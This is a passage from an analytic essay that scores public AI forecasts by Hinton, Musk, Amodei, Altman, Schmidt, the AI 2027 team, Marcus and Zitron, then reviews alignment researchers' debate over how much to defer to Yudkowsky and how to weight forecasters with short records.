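Leaders may also be optimists whose forecasts happened to cover a period of fast progress, much as an economist who always expects high inflation looks wise when prices surge. There is also a selection effect, because if AI had stalled after 2022, the people now running the largest AI companies would be less prominent and journalists would be quoting other people. The climate results show optimists faring worse in a slower field.

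Later results could distinguish optimism from private information. An optimist will overestimate progress as soon as it slows, while a well-informed leader would see the slowdown before others and say so. The same test applies to subjects where leaders have no inside information. Most forecasters, Todd included, expected no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026, and Todd found none. A habit of predicting rapid change would have made forecasts on those questions less accurate, even while benchmark scores rose faster than almost anyone had forecast.

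## The records of prominent AI forecasters

Panels show how well groups forecast AI, but news readers usually hear from one person at a time. Seven people and one team have made AI forecasts famous enough for others to check. Hinton, Musk, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress, as did the scenario *AI 2027*. Gary Marcus and Ed Zitron doubted it. The exact wording of each forecast matters because later summaries often drop a hedge or broaden the claim.

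### Hinton on radiologists

At a 2016 machine learning conference in Toronto, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, whom he compared to "the coyote that's already over the edge of the cliff", according to the podcast Data Skeptic. He said it was "just completely obvious" that in five years deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) would do better than radiologists, then added, "it might be ten years". AI Forecast Ledger's entry includes the five-year estimate but not the ten-year one.

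Radiologists have prospered since then. The Ledger cites a count of American radiologists that rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, during a persistent shortage. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts their average salary in 2025 at $571,000.

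These figures bear more on Hinton's advice than on his prediction. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, distinguishes the two. Hinton predicted that software would do better than radiologists, which a count of radiologists cannot settle. His advice to stop training radiologists was clearly bad. Radiology training takes about five years after medical school, so hospitals that followed the advice in 2016 would have had too few new radiologists from about 2021, in the middle of the shortage.

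Gans also remembers Hinton's extraordinary confidence. Two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage with him and did not object. A listener might have taken their silence as agreement. But all three knew far more about neural networks than about a radiologist's working day, so they were likely to make the same mistake. If "completely obvious" meant a 95% probability, Hinton's failed five-year forecast has a Brier score of 1.805.

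AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that in May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong on timing but not direction. He now expects AI to make radiologists more efficient and more accurate, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He admitted a real error but understated it. If he had meant only image analysis, his advice to stop training radiologists did not follow, because they also do other work.

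### Executives with short deadlines

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Marcus and the Ledger both count this as a miss. Because Musk said "my guess" and "probably", the forecast can fairly be read as about 60%, which gives a Brier score of 0.72, much better than Hinton's. Whether the forecast has come true since depends on what "smarter" covers. AI now outdoes nearly everyone at proving theorems, but Marcus points out that it still makes things up, something sensible people usually avoid.

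On 31 August 2026, Musk forecast that AI would do everything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus calls this the old forecast with the date quietly pushed back. That is a little unfair, because the new claim leaves out physical work and sets a higher standard for digital work, but Musk did not mention the earlier date. Marcus says he offered to bet a million dollars against each forecast and that Musk never responded.

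Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic and a former research scientist. In March 2025 he said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. The deadline was September 2025, and the Ledger counts the prediction as a miss. In April 2025 Schmidt said that AI was writing only 10% to 20% of the code in the research programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic.

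Amodei did not say whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said that the 90% figure was already true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. If he meant only those companies, he was about a month late, although the evidence for that is his own word. If he meant all software, he was wrong. Even a correct prediction would have been weaker evidence about programmers' jobs than listeners might think, because someone can leave all the typing to a machine and still decide what it should write. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude "leads" just over 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026.

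Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, so this forecast will resolve soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but says the prediction would be better if it were more precise and included intermediate predictions that people could check. The post calls the prediction unlikely to come true.

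Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The Ledger counts this as a miss too, but a strict scorer would leave it out because Altman wrote only that it "may" happen, which no outcome can prove wrong. The outcome was mixed. OpenAI's general-purpose agent, released in July 2025, struggled to attract users, while Anthropic's coding agent was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September.

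In a speech in April 2025, Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that within a year AI would replace most programmers (SAN, *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*) and match the best graduate students in mathematics. The two predictions turned out very differently.

The mathematics forecast was good. AI had already reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026, a month after Schmidt's deadline. Patel writes that in the autumn AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. A strict scorer could object that graduate students also learn to find good questions. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can do this.

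The programming forecast failed, since most programmers still had jobs in April 2026. In a later interview published by The Singju Post, Schmidt said programmers were becoming directors of programming systems. He expected the very best to become more valuable, because people still have to control these systems. Schmidt had introduced both forecasts as what "we believe, as an industry", so a listener who then heard them from an AI company should not have counted that as independent evidence.

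### The *AI 2027* scenario

The most detailed forecast came from the AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who risked his OpenAI shares. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes the next few years quarter by quarter, with numbers. In its scenario, AI learns to do all coding in 2027, then speeds up AI research until it far exceeds human ability. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

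Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, measuring the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the pace in their scenario. The scenario predicted that AI's score on a test of fixing software would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so AI made about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

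Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress, averaged by category, ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they rejected that method because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. They deserve some credit for choosing the less flattering method, since people who grade their own forecasts can be generous, as Kurzweil was.

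The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the scenario's estimate of how much AI speeds up research inside AI companies had moved at only 17% of the predicted pace. The project replied that this was mostly because it now thought the speed-up had been smaller to begin with, but even so, the 2025 estimate was too high.

In August 2026 the project repeated the exercise with more data. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario did worst on politics and public opinion. It predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which has not happened as far as outsiders can tell. Its least accurate prediction was for a survey measure of how much the American public worries about AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues had also expected the leading company to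 be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the gap in 2025 was two months at most.

Three months later, AI progress may have moved from behind the scenario to ahead of it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times, which matches 2^0.8 and is five months ahead of the scenario. But METR would not be surprised by an overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and the same calculation then puts AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4 times. The five-month lead is much less certain than the earlier lag, which is based on published scores and revenues.

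### Two sceptics

Marcus has been pessimistic about the industry for years. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, his March 2022 essay, badly misjudged the progress that followed, though a strict scorer would leave it out because it gave no date for its prediction. Patel recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and had solved a Millennium Prize problem by the autumn of 2026. In Marcus's defence, the essay also urged researchers to combine neural networks with methods that use explicit rules, and today's systems do run code and proof checkers.

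Marcus did better over shorter periods. Early in 2024 he predicted that the year would bring price wars and several models at the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, but no great advance and no robust solution to models inventing facts. Most of this happened, although o3, which OpenAI announced that December, cast doubt on his prediction of no great advance. Marcus was also right to doubt Musk's date of 2025. The pattern resembles Bryan Caplan's record of betting against unrealistic claims.

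At the end of 2024, Marcus also proposed ten challenges to Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, to measure what AI could do by the end of 2027. They ranged from tasks ordinary people could do to tasks only exceptional people could do. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that AI had solved "approximately zero" of them. Marcus set the challenges and is judging them, so an independent scorer would make the result more convincing.

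Zitron is a writer and podcaster who also runs a public relations firm. Luu wrote in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that Zitron was the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had come across. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that companies such as Google and Microsoft were putting AI into everything because they had run out of ways to grow. From 2023 to 2025, Meta's revenue grew by 49%, that of Google's parent company by 31% and Microsoft's by 34%.

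Zitron also ridiculed Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini AI model, saying the company should have fired its chief executive over the target. Gemini reached 750 million users. According to Luu, Zitron thought the coding company Cursor had no realistic buyer, but it later sold for $60 billion. The forum user simianwords quotes Zitron writing in 2024 that he saw no signs that the design behind language models could do "significantly more than it currently does". Models with the same basic design later won Olympiad gold.

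Luu examines Zitron's confidence as closely as his errors. Someone who is 99.9% sure should be wrong once in a thousand times, so even one miss at that level suggests serious overconfidence, and Zitron had several. Critics on Reddit claimed that Zitron had predicted OpenAI's collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the post and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money. OpenAI raised the money, so Zitron was right, but Luu did not count the prediction because almost nothing could have proved it wrong.

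Luu's sample is not random either. A Reddit post mocking Zitron's record prompted the review, and Luu took the predictions from a list that ChatGPT produced, with no attempt to favour hits or misses. Luu then read the linked posts and dropped any predictions that couldn't be tested. Luu plainly dislikes Zitron's writing and expects the review to contain mistakes. But company revenues and user numbers are public, so a reader who distrusts Luu can check most of the verdicts in a few minutes.

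### Eight records side by side

All eight forecasters are able people. The table lists intelligence only where it is the main reason that listeners give the forecaster weight.

| Forecaster | Main signals | Resolved predictions found | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Inventive success, sincerity | 1 | Miss | Too fast |
| Musk | Wealth, inventive success | 1 | Miss | Too fast |
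| Amodei | Wealth, research success | 1 | Miss, unless he meant only some companies | Too fast |
| Altman | Wealth | 1 | Miss, though hedged with "may" | Too fast |
| Schmidt | Wealth | 2 | 1 hit (mathematics), 1 miss (jobs) | Too fast on jobs |
| *AI 2027* team | Sincerity | 15 figures for 2025 | 65% of predicted pace, later 70% to 90% | Too fast until late 2026 |
| Marcus | Intelligence, academic standing | 3 | 2 mostly right, 1 wrong | Too slow |
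| Zitron | Sincere manner | At least 4 | All misses | Too slow |

The signals do not separate the good records from the bad. Four of the five rich or inventive forecasters have no clear hit, and Schmidt has one. Kokotajlo gave the strongest evidence of sincerity, and his team has the best-documented record, but that is because the team wrote down numbers, which an insincere team could also do. The eight forecasters are all clever and nearly all famous, so they are too few and too alike to show whether intelligence improves forecasts.

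The records are also too short to rank the forecasters. Suppose again that 30% of a skilled forecaster's bold calls come true, compared with 5% for others. A single miss then multiplies the odds that someone is skilled by 0.70/0.95, or 0.74. A listener who thought Hinton 50% likely to be a skilled forecaster should lower that only to 42% after his missed prediction about radiologists.

The Ledger's overall result, one hit in five, is also weak evidence. For comparison, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten dated predictions and grades them the following year. It counts 33 of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as hits (48%), 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. A forecaster with a true hit rate of 48% would still get at most one of five forecasts right about 21% of the time. The report grades itself, so its figure is probably a little generous,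 but 69 forecasts are much better evidence of its skill than one forecast is of Hinton's.

The Ledger's choice of predictions is also a problem, because it looks for the most publicized ones, which tend to be bold. Predictions also become famous when they fail. Most people who remember Schmidt's speech remember his prediction about programmers, and few remember the one about mathematicians. The one correct prediction on the Ledger's list comes from a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and got far less attention than Hinton's coyote remark.

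These records also depend on the period, since all of the predictions except Hinton's came due between 2022 and 2026, when AI advanced faster than most experts expected. Even so, the optimists usually predicted dates that were too early, which suggests they were overconfident about timing. The sceptics would look wiser if progress had stalled, and they still may if it stalls later.

### Early, and better on machines than on jobs

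Most of the optimists' errors concerned timing. The things that Amodei and Altman predicted have at least begun to happen inside AI companies, and the events in *AI 2027* were mostly happening later than it predicted. If events move at 70% to 90% of a scenario's pace, each stage takes between 1.1 and 1.4 times as long as the scenario allows. Readers can easily correct for that by stretching the timeline, but a sceptic's forecast that something will not happen is harder to correct because it has no date to adjust.

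However, the multiplier works only for forecasts about capabilities, not jobs. The number of radiologists grew, although they had been expected to disappear. Schmidt was close to right about AI matching mathematicians' abilities but completely wrong about programmers' jobs, in the same speech and with the same deadline. *AI 2027* did well at forecasting how much computing power companies would buy but badly at forecasting how the public would react.

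A correct forecast of what a machine can do can still lead to a wrong forecast of how many workers will be needed. Suppose that reading scans takes half of a radiologist's time and AI makes it twice as fast. Each patient then needs only 75% as much of the radiologist's time, so one radiologist can serve a third more patients. If demand also grows by a third, which takes about 3% a year for ten years, hospitals need as many radiologists as before. If it grows faster, they need more. To forecast employment, Hinton had to know how radiologists spend their day, how much cheaper or better scans would become, and how many more scans doctors would then order, and his work on neural networks covered none of these.

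This pattern supports giving technologists some extra weight when they forecast what AI will be able to do in the next year or two, and very little when they forecast what society will do with it. It also bears on Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate for human extinction, which depends on both kinds of forecast.

Revenue is an exception to this pattern. It depends on customers as well as machines, and *AI 2027* slightly underestimated it, as most forecasters did. Spending on AI may be easier to predict than employment because companies can buy a new tool within weeks, while professions take decades to change.

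### Moved deadlines

When a predicted date passes without the event, a forecaster can admit the miss, reinterpret the forecast, stop giving dates, or set a new date. Musk set a new date. Hinton eventually admitted a miss while also reinterpreting his forecast. Zitron wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu found that after this he made fewer dated predictions and more predictions that nobody could prove wrong.

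A forecaster can reasonably postpone a predicted date. Suppose someone believes that a breakthrough has the same chance of coming each month until it does, with a 50% chance that it comes within 20 months. If 28 months pass without it, their median is still 20 months away. The predicted date has moved by 28 months, though their view has not changed. They should have given a wait that long about a 38% chance, so a single postponement is weak evidence against them.

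Repeated postponements are much stronger evidence against a forecaster than a single missed date. Marcus writes that Musk has made overoptimistic predictions about driverless cars for a decade. If Musk had made ten yearly forecasts, each with an independent 50% chance of coming true, all ten would fail about one time in a thousand. The true probability is higher because related forecasts tend to fail together, but after several misses a listener should stop taking the forecaster's dates at face value.

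A forecaster who has used all the available evidence cannot know whether the next revision will be up or down, because anyone who expected to raise an estimate next month would raise it today. Good forecasters should therefore revise their probabilities sometimes up and sometimes down, as the AI Futures Project has done.

| Date | What the project changed |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* makes 2027 the most likely year, with somewhat later medians |
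| December 2025 | A new model predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's median moves to November 2027, while Lifland's is January 2030 |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers at some point in 2027 |

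The AI Futures Project explained each change to its forecasts when it made it, so even a reader who distrusts the forecasts can see where they failed. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) says that the dates moved later largely because the new model expected less help from AI in research before coding was fully automated. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why they moved earlier again. In November, Lifland and colleagues reported that even their most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one METR's figures implied, and they listed ways the model might have gone wrong.

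Openness has a drawback, because the record also shows how unstable the forecasts are. A government that had planned around the median of December 2025 would have needed a new plan within a year. But hiding the instability would not have removed it, and would have misled the government about how firm the date was.

### Changing one's mind in public

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a widely followed podcast on AI, published an essay on 13 November 2026 describing a change of mind. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The essay gives both views and the evidence that changed Patel's mind, chiefly METR's report and the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

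In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Patel still argues that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness at work. But Patel now thinks that AI can automate AI research despite those gaps, because such research, like mathematics, offers quick, measurable results.

Other announced changes of mind are harder to use, because a change is informative only if the old view was on record. In September 2026, Altman said that a year earlier he had not expected superintelligence soon, but that now it might happen. Marcus, who quotes the remark, objects that Altman had made very large claims for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. Those claims stopped short of superintelligence, so they are compatible with the remark. But Altman had also written in January 2025 that OpenAI was setting its sights on superintelligence, without giving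 a clear date, so a listener cannot tell how far his view has moved.

In 2017 Eric Schmidt told a security conference that he had been "proven completely wrong" about AI, having doubted its value while he ran Google (Hackett 2017, *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt*). Despite admitting this error, he made the opposite one in 2025, when he overestimated how fast AI would replace programmers.

It is an open question whether AI forecasters who change their minds in public are more accurate. In the Good Judgment Project, people who updated often tended to be more accurate, but those who revised in large jumps tended to be less so. Patel's forecast moved by several years in about three months, which looks like a large jump. The change may still have been right, because METR's report was unusually big news, and small revisions are better only when news arrives gradually.

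Several changes of mind at once are also weaker evidence than they seem. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the people who shortened their forecasts that month and describes them as responding to the same report. Patel also wrote much of the essay with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. If METR's estimate turns out to be too high, most of these forecasts will be wrong for the same reason. Mowshowitz also lists many people who remain sceptical, whose views a listener should count too.

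Forecasters can hold to a failed prediction for the rest of their lives. Luu compares Zitron with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted imminent mass famine. India's food production rose instead, but in 2015 Ehrlich said that his language "would be even more apocalyptic today", and he held to his view until he died in 2026. A reader in 1968 could not have told from his eminence or evident sincerity that he was wrong.

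Some current forecasters disagree about things that time can settle. In a debate published on 27 November 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and the researcher Ege Erdil put it at around 20%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, adds that Erdil expects full automation around 2040. If Kokotajlo's figure is taken as 50%, the odds in his favour would be multiplied by 2.5 if the event happened, and the odds in Erdil's favour would be multiplied by 1.6 if it didn't. Neither result would establish who forecasts better. Erdil also predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Those predictions are precise enough for anyone to check, and listeners would learn more from a few dozen like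 them than from another interview about the fate of humanity.

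## The debate over deference among alignment researchers

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have long disagreed about how much to defer to Eliezer Yudkowsky. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to develop and popularise the worry that AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone. By 2022 Yudkowsky was writing that this was virtually certain to happen, and many people new to the field believed him.

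In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel argued that people should defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk no more than to any other smart person who has thought about it for a long time. He still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and noted that Yudkowsky himself had warned against too much deference. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits.

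### Garfinkel's examples

Garfinkel gave six examples of what he saw as dramatic and overconfident judgements. Five are in the table, and the sixth was that Yudkowsky had never, as far as Garfinkel knew, publicly taken this mixed record into account.

| Date | What Yudkowsky expected or argued | How it has held up |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Advanced nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default | Wrong |
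| 2001 | His small team would build AI that surpassed people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| 2008 | A small team with little computing power would find a few deep insights, and its AI would then rapidly improve itself | Wrong so far about the team and the computing power |
| Early 2010s | The chance of doom from AI was around 50% | Unresolved, but Garfinkel thought the arguments had large gaps |
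| 2016 | Theorems about consistent preferences help to show that advanced AI would be dangerous | Disputed |

Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often pointed to his own successes. Reflecting on the post later, Garfinkel wrote that he had read old papers and mailing lists and come to think that an overconfident forecast had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He wrote down the cases that came to mind, then realised he couldn't show that they were typical. He also conceded that he had not properly supported his main claim, because he had never weighed the bad forecasts against Yudkowsky's years of work on the subject. He said he would now qualify or drop the 2016 example.

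Even a skilled forecaster makes many mistakes, so a critic's examples of them can't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong. They are better evidence that he has sounded very sure when he was wrong, which is a reason to treat his probabilities as less extreme.

Critics also objected that Yudkowsky made the two clearest misses when he was about 20, and that he has disowned his work from before 2003. The 2001 document even described its dates as "only a guess". Garfinkel answered that 20 is not that young, and that the 1999 nanotechnology forecast closely resembled Yudkowsky's current one, since both gave a new technology a very high chance of killing everyone soon. Yudkowsky had also devoted years of work to the earlier forecast, so it was more than a passing opinion. The similarity makes that forecast relevant despite its age, though a single miss from so long ago should count for little.

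### Original thinkers and reliable probabilities

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. He argued that most people have no such misses because they never made big claims, partly because they lacked the early insights. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but still thought people should defer more to the general direction of his views than to almost anyone else's. Another commenter thought that from about 2004 to 2014 nobody had been a better guide to AI and its risks than Yudkowsky, then decided that Bostrom had probably been slightly better. The same commenter advised people to move towards Yudkowsky's probabilities without adopting them.

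This defence is right that Yudkowsky was warning about AI long before Hinton and hundreds of other scientists did so in public. But Garfinkel answered that whether someone is an unusually original thinker is a separate question from whether their probabilities deserve unusual weight. The first person to take a theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their ideas, and some are early because they are overconfident and believed the idea before the evidence justified it. People who start out sceptical and are later persuaded have shown that they can change their minds, which a pioneer may never have had to do. Garfinkel still favours deferring somewhat more to pioneers, other things being equal.

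Ngo doubted that exact probabilities matter much, because he thought deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought this was true for researchers but not for people who have to make decisions now. For example, a funder who wants to prevent human extinction might have to choose between AI safety and pandemic prevention. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, preventing a pandemic matters in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, it matters in more than half. Other commenters guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was about 95%, but even then preventing a pandemic would matter in only one case in 20.

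Ngo argued on the other side that partly deferring to Yudkowsky would rarely change a funding decision in so uncertain a field. In his example, an organisation's value depends on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are true, and Yudkowsky gives them 90% and Ngo 10%. If Ngo halves Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence and gives the result a weight of 30%, the combined estimate is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 20%. The organisation then looks twice as valuable as it did on Ngo's estimate alone. Ngo also suggested dividing the money among worldviews and spending each share on what is most important according to that worldview. Shah found that reasonable but pointed out that cutting someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 would still move a fifth of the budget.

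The two calculations differ because Shah compared two ways to spend money, one of which is nearly worthless if Yudkowsky is right, while Ngo estimated the value of a single organisation. A funder choosing between causes therefore needs to know whether the risk is 5% or 95%, but a researcher choosing which arguments to study can mostly do without that number.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

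Yudkowsky has also made a forecast that others could score. In November 2021 he discussed AI progress with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected smoother change. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% probability that an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and reported Yudkowsky's probability as at least 16%.

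In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). Christiano conceded. Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, Yudkowsky's prediction has a Brier score of 1.41 and Christiano's 1.69, both poor. Yudkowsky also did better than the tournament's superforecasters, who had given AI gold a 2.3% chance.

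Christiano had calculated in advance how the result would change the weight a listener gave each forecaster. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a listener who combined their forecasts by Bayes' rule would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's relative weight would have risen by a factor of only 1.1. Readers thought doubling was too strong, and one proposed a factor of about 1.05. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change the weights much, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question. A listener who began with equal weights would end with 67% on Yudkowsky after doubling, or 51% using the factor of 1.05.

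The smaller change seems closer to right. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. Neither system solved the sixth problem, which was much harder. Christiano had put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%. Yudkowsky's medal forecast was closer, but partly because that year's problems suited machines.

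Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for predictions that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too could take a surprising position. They found none that would resolve before what Christiano called "the end of days". People can disagree enormously about extinction while expecting similar things over the next few years. This fits the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's finding that short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to estimates of long-run risk.

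Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast has had mixed results. The leading AI systems came from large companies that spent heavily on computing power, much as the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in that debate, expected when he stressed computing power and data. But METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research supports the idea that AI would help to improve itself. The sudden leap that Yudkowsky imagined has not happened, and his central prediction of human extinction can't be checked in time to be useful.

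### The case for modesty

Ngo ended one comment by calling for the destruction of "modesty epistemology". *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues for a strong version of modesty, in which your own conviction should count for no more than that of one other equally good judge. Suppose Adam gives an 80% chance that a tree is an oak and Beatrice gives 40%. They are equally reliable, and each has heard all the other's reasons. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%. Adam has no better grounds than the outsider for preferring his own judgement, so he should say 60% too. If he then moves back towards 80% because the shape of the leaves still convinces him, he counts the leaves twice, since his original 80% already reflected them.

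Lewis applies the same reasoning to people who think they have found a decisive argument. If the experts already know the argument and still disagree, they probably know something else that weakens it. Someone with new evidence should estimate what the experts would conclude after seeing it, then publish it and find out. Lewis thinks even the best-known contrarians resemble venture capitalists, because their bold guesses come true more often than chance but usually fail. A good contrarian's attack should reduce confidence in a consensus, but not so much that everyone adopts the contrarian's view. By that rule, Yudkowsky's estimate should raise a cautious reader's probability of disaster but leave it well short of 95%.

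It is hard to choose which experts to defer to. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether vastly more powerful explosives were possible. Explosives experts would have said no, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Someone deferring to experts on AI risk could turn to the people who build AI, to superforecasters or to alignment researchers, and would get different answers. Garfinkel notes that people who spend years thinking about AI risk may overestimate it, because those who were never worried went into other work. Lewis admits that choosing among these groups already requires some understanding of the subject.

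Lewis also accepts that a field in which everyone deferred would discover nothing new, because nobody would test the arguments. A researcher who adopts someone else's probability cannot tell what should change it. *Dangers of deference* (2022) attributes this to the detail lost when an opinion is copied. For example, early arguments for AI risk often assumed a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, and by 2022 many researchers no longer found that assumption convincing. Researchers who had copied Yudkowsky's probability without understanding the argument could not work out how much of the danger remained without a sudden jump, so they had to wait for him to revise it.

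Buck (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, suggests a middle course in which researchers record every step in an argument that they have taken on trust. For example, a researcher who accepts Hinton's premise that AI systems develop goals of their own, but has never looked at the experiments, would mark that step and know what to check first.

### Own impressions and borrowed ones

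Deference does most harm when people don't mention it. Suppose one of ten researchers gives a 95% chance of disaster. The other nine would each say 10% from their own reading, but each moves halfway towards the first and reports 52.5%. The average survey answer is then about 57% and the median is 52.5%, whereas the average of their own impressions is 18.5% and the median is 10%. The first researcher's opinion has a weight of 55% in the survey average, instead of the 10% it would have if nobody deferred.

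Researchers keep their own estimate separate from the one that defers to other people. MichaelA (2021), in *Independent impressions*, defines an independent impression as what you would believe if you ignored the fact that other people hold their views, though you may use any of their reasons that you know. An all-things-considered belief also takes other people's opinions into account. MichaelA recommends saying which of the two you are reporting, feeling free to report an independent impression even when experts disagree with it, and basing decisions on the all-things-considered belief. Lewis draws the same distinction and thinks the independent impression is usually more helpful to publish, because other people can then combine it with their own.

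Some readers wanted researchers to act on their own impressions too. One argued that the field's choice of projects would then roughly match the spread of opinion, whereas if everybody acted on the same combined view, too many people might work on the most popular scenario. People also understand their own reasons better and may work harder on a project they believe in. MichaelA replied that people have different skills. Alice may think X is more important than Y, but if she is far better at Y and trusts Bob, who thinks Y matters more, everyone may gain if she works on Y. Other readers doubted that anyone can keep their own impression separate from the combined view for long. This is a fair worry, but researchers could reduce the problem by writing down their impressions before reading what others think.

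The alignment researcher Tsvi gives an example of undeclared deference in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025). Asked in 2016 why he or she worked on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, Tsvi gave a long technical justification. Tsvi now wishes the answer had been that Yudkowsky was working on it, it seemed interesting, and Tsvi knew mathematics. Many people deferred in this way, and Tsvi thinks the field consequently put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous AI. If they had said openly that they were relying on Yudkowsky, critics could have challenged his reasons instead of an apparent consensus.

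Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, objected that people who planned to spend their careers on AI safety could have formed their own judgement first. Dai had criticised some of Yudkowsky's strategic choices at the time, including the hope that a small team could win the race to build AI, and thought that people had mistaken Yudkowsky's skill at explaining the problem for skill at choosing a strategy. Tsvi agreed that people should defer less but doubted that newcomers could master every hard question before starting work. Being open about deference takes little effort and keeps the same opinion from being counted several times, but only independent work will reveal when the person everyone trusts is wrong.

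### Weighting a prophet with five resolved predictions

A researcher who decides to defer somewhat to a prophet still has to choose a weight, and a short record can't justify a large one. In the Good Judgment Project, where people answered about 121 questions each, the internal consistency of their accuracy scores was 0.88. This measure, also called reliability, is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects lasting differences between them, with luck accounting for the rest. A standard formula turns it into an estimate for a record of n questions:

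reliability = n / (n + 16.5)

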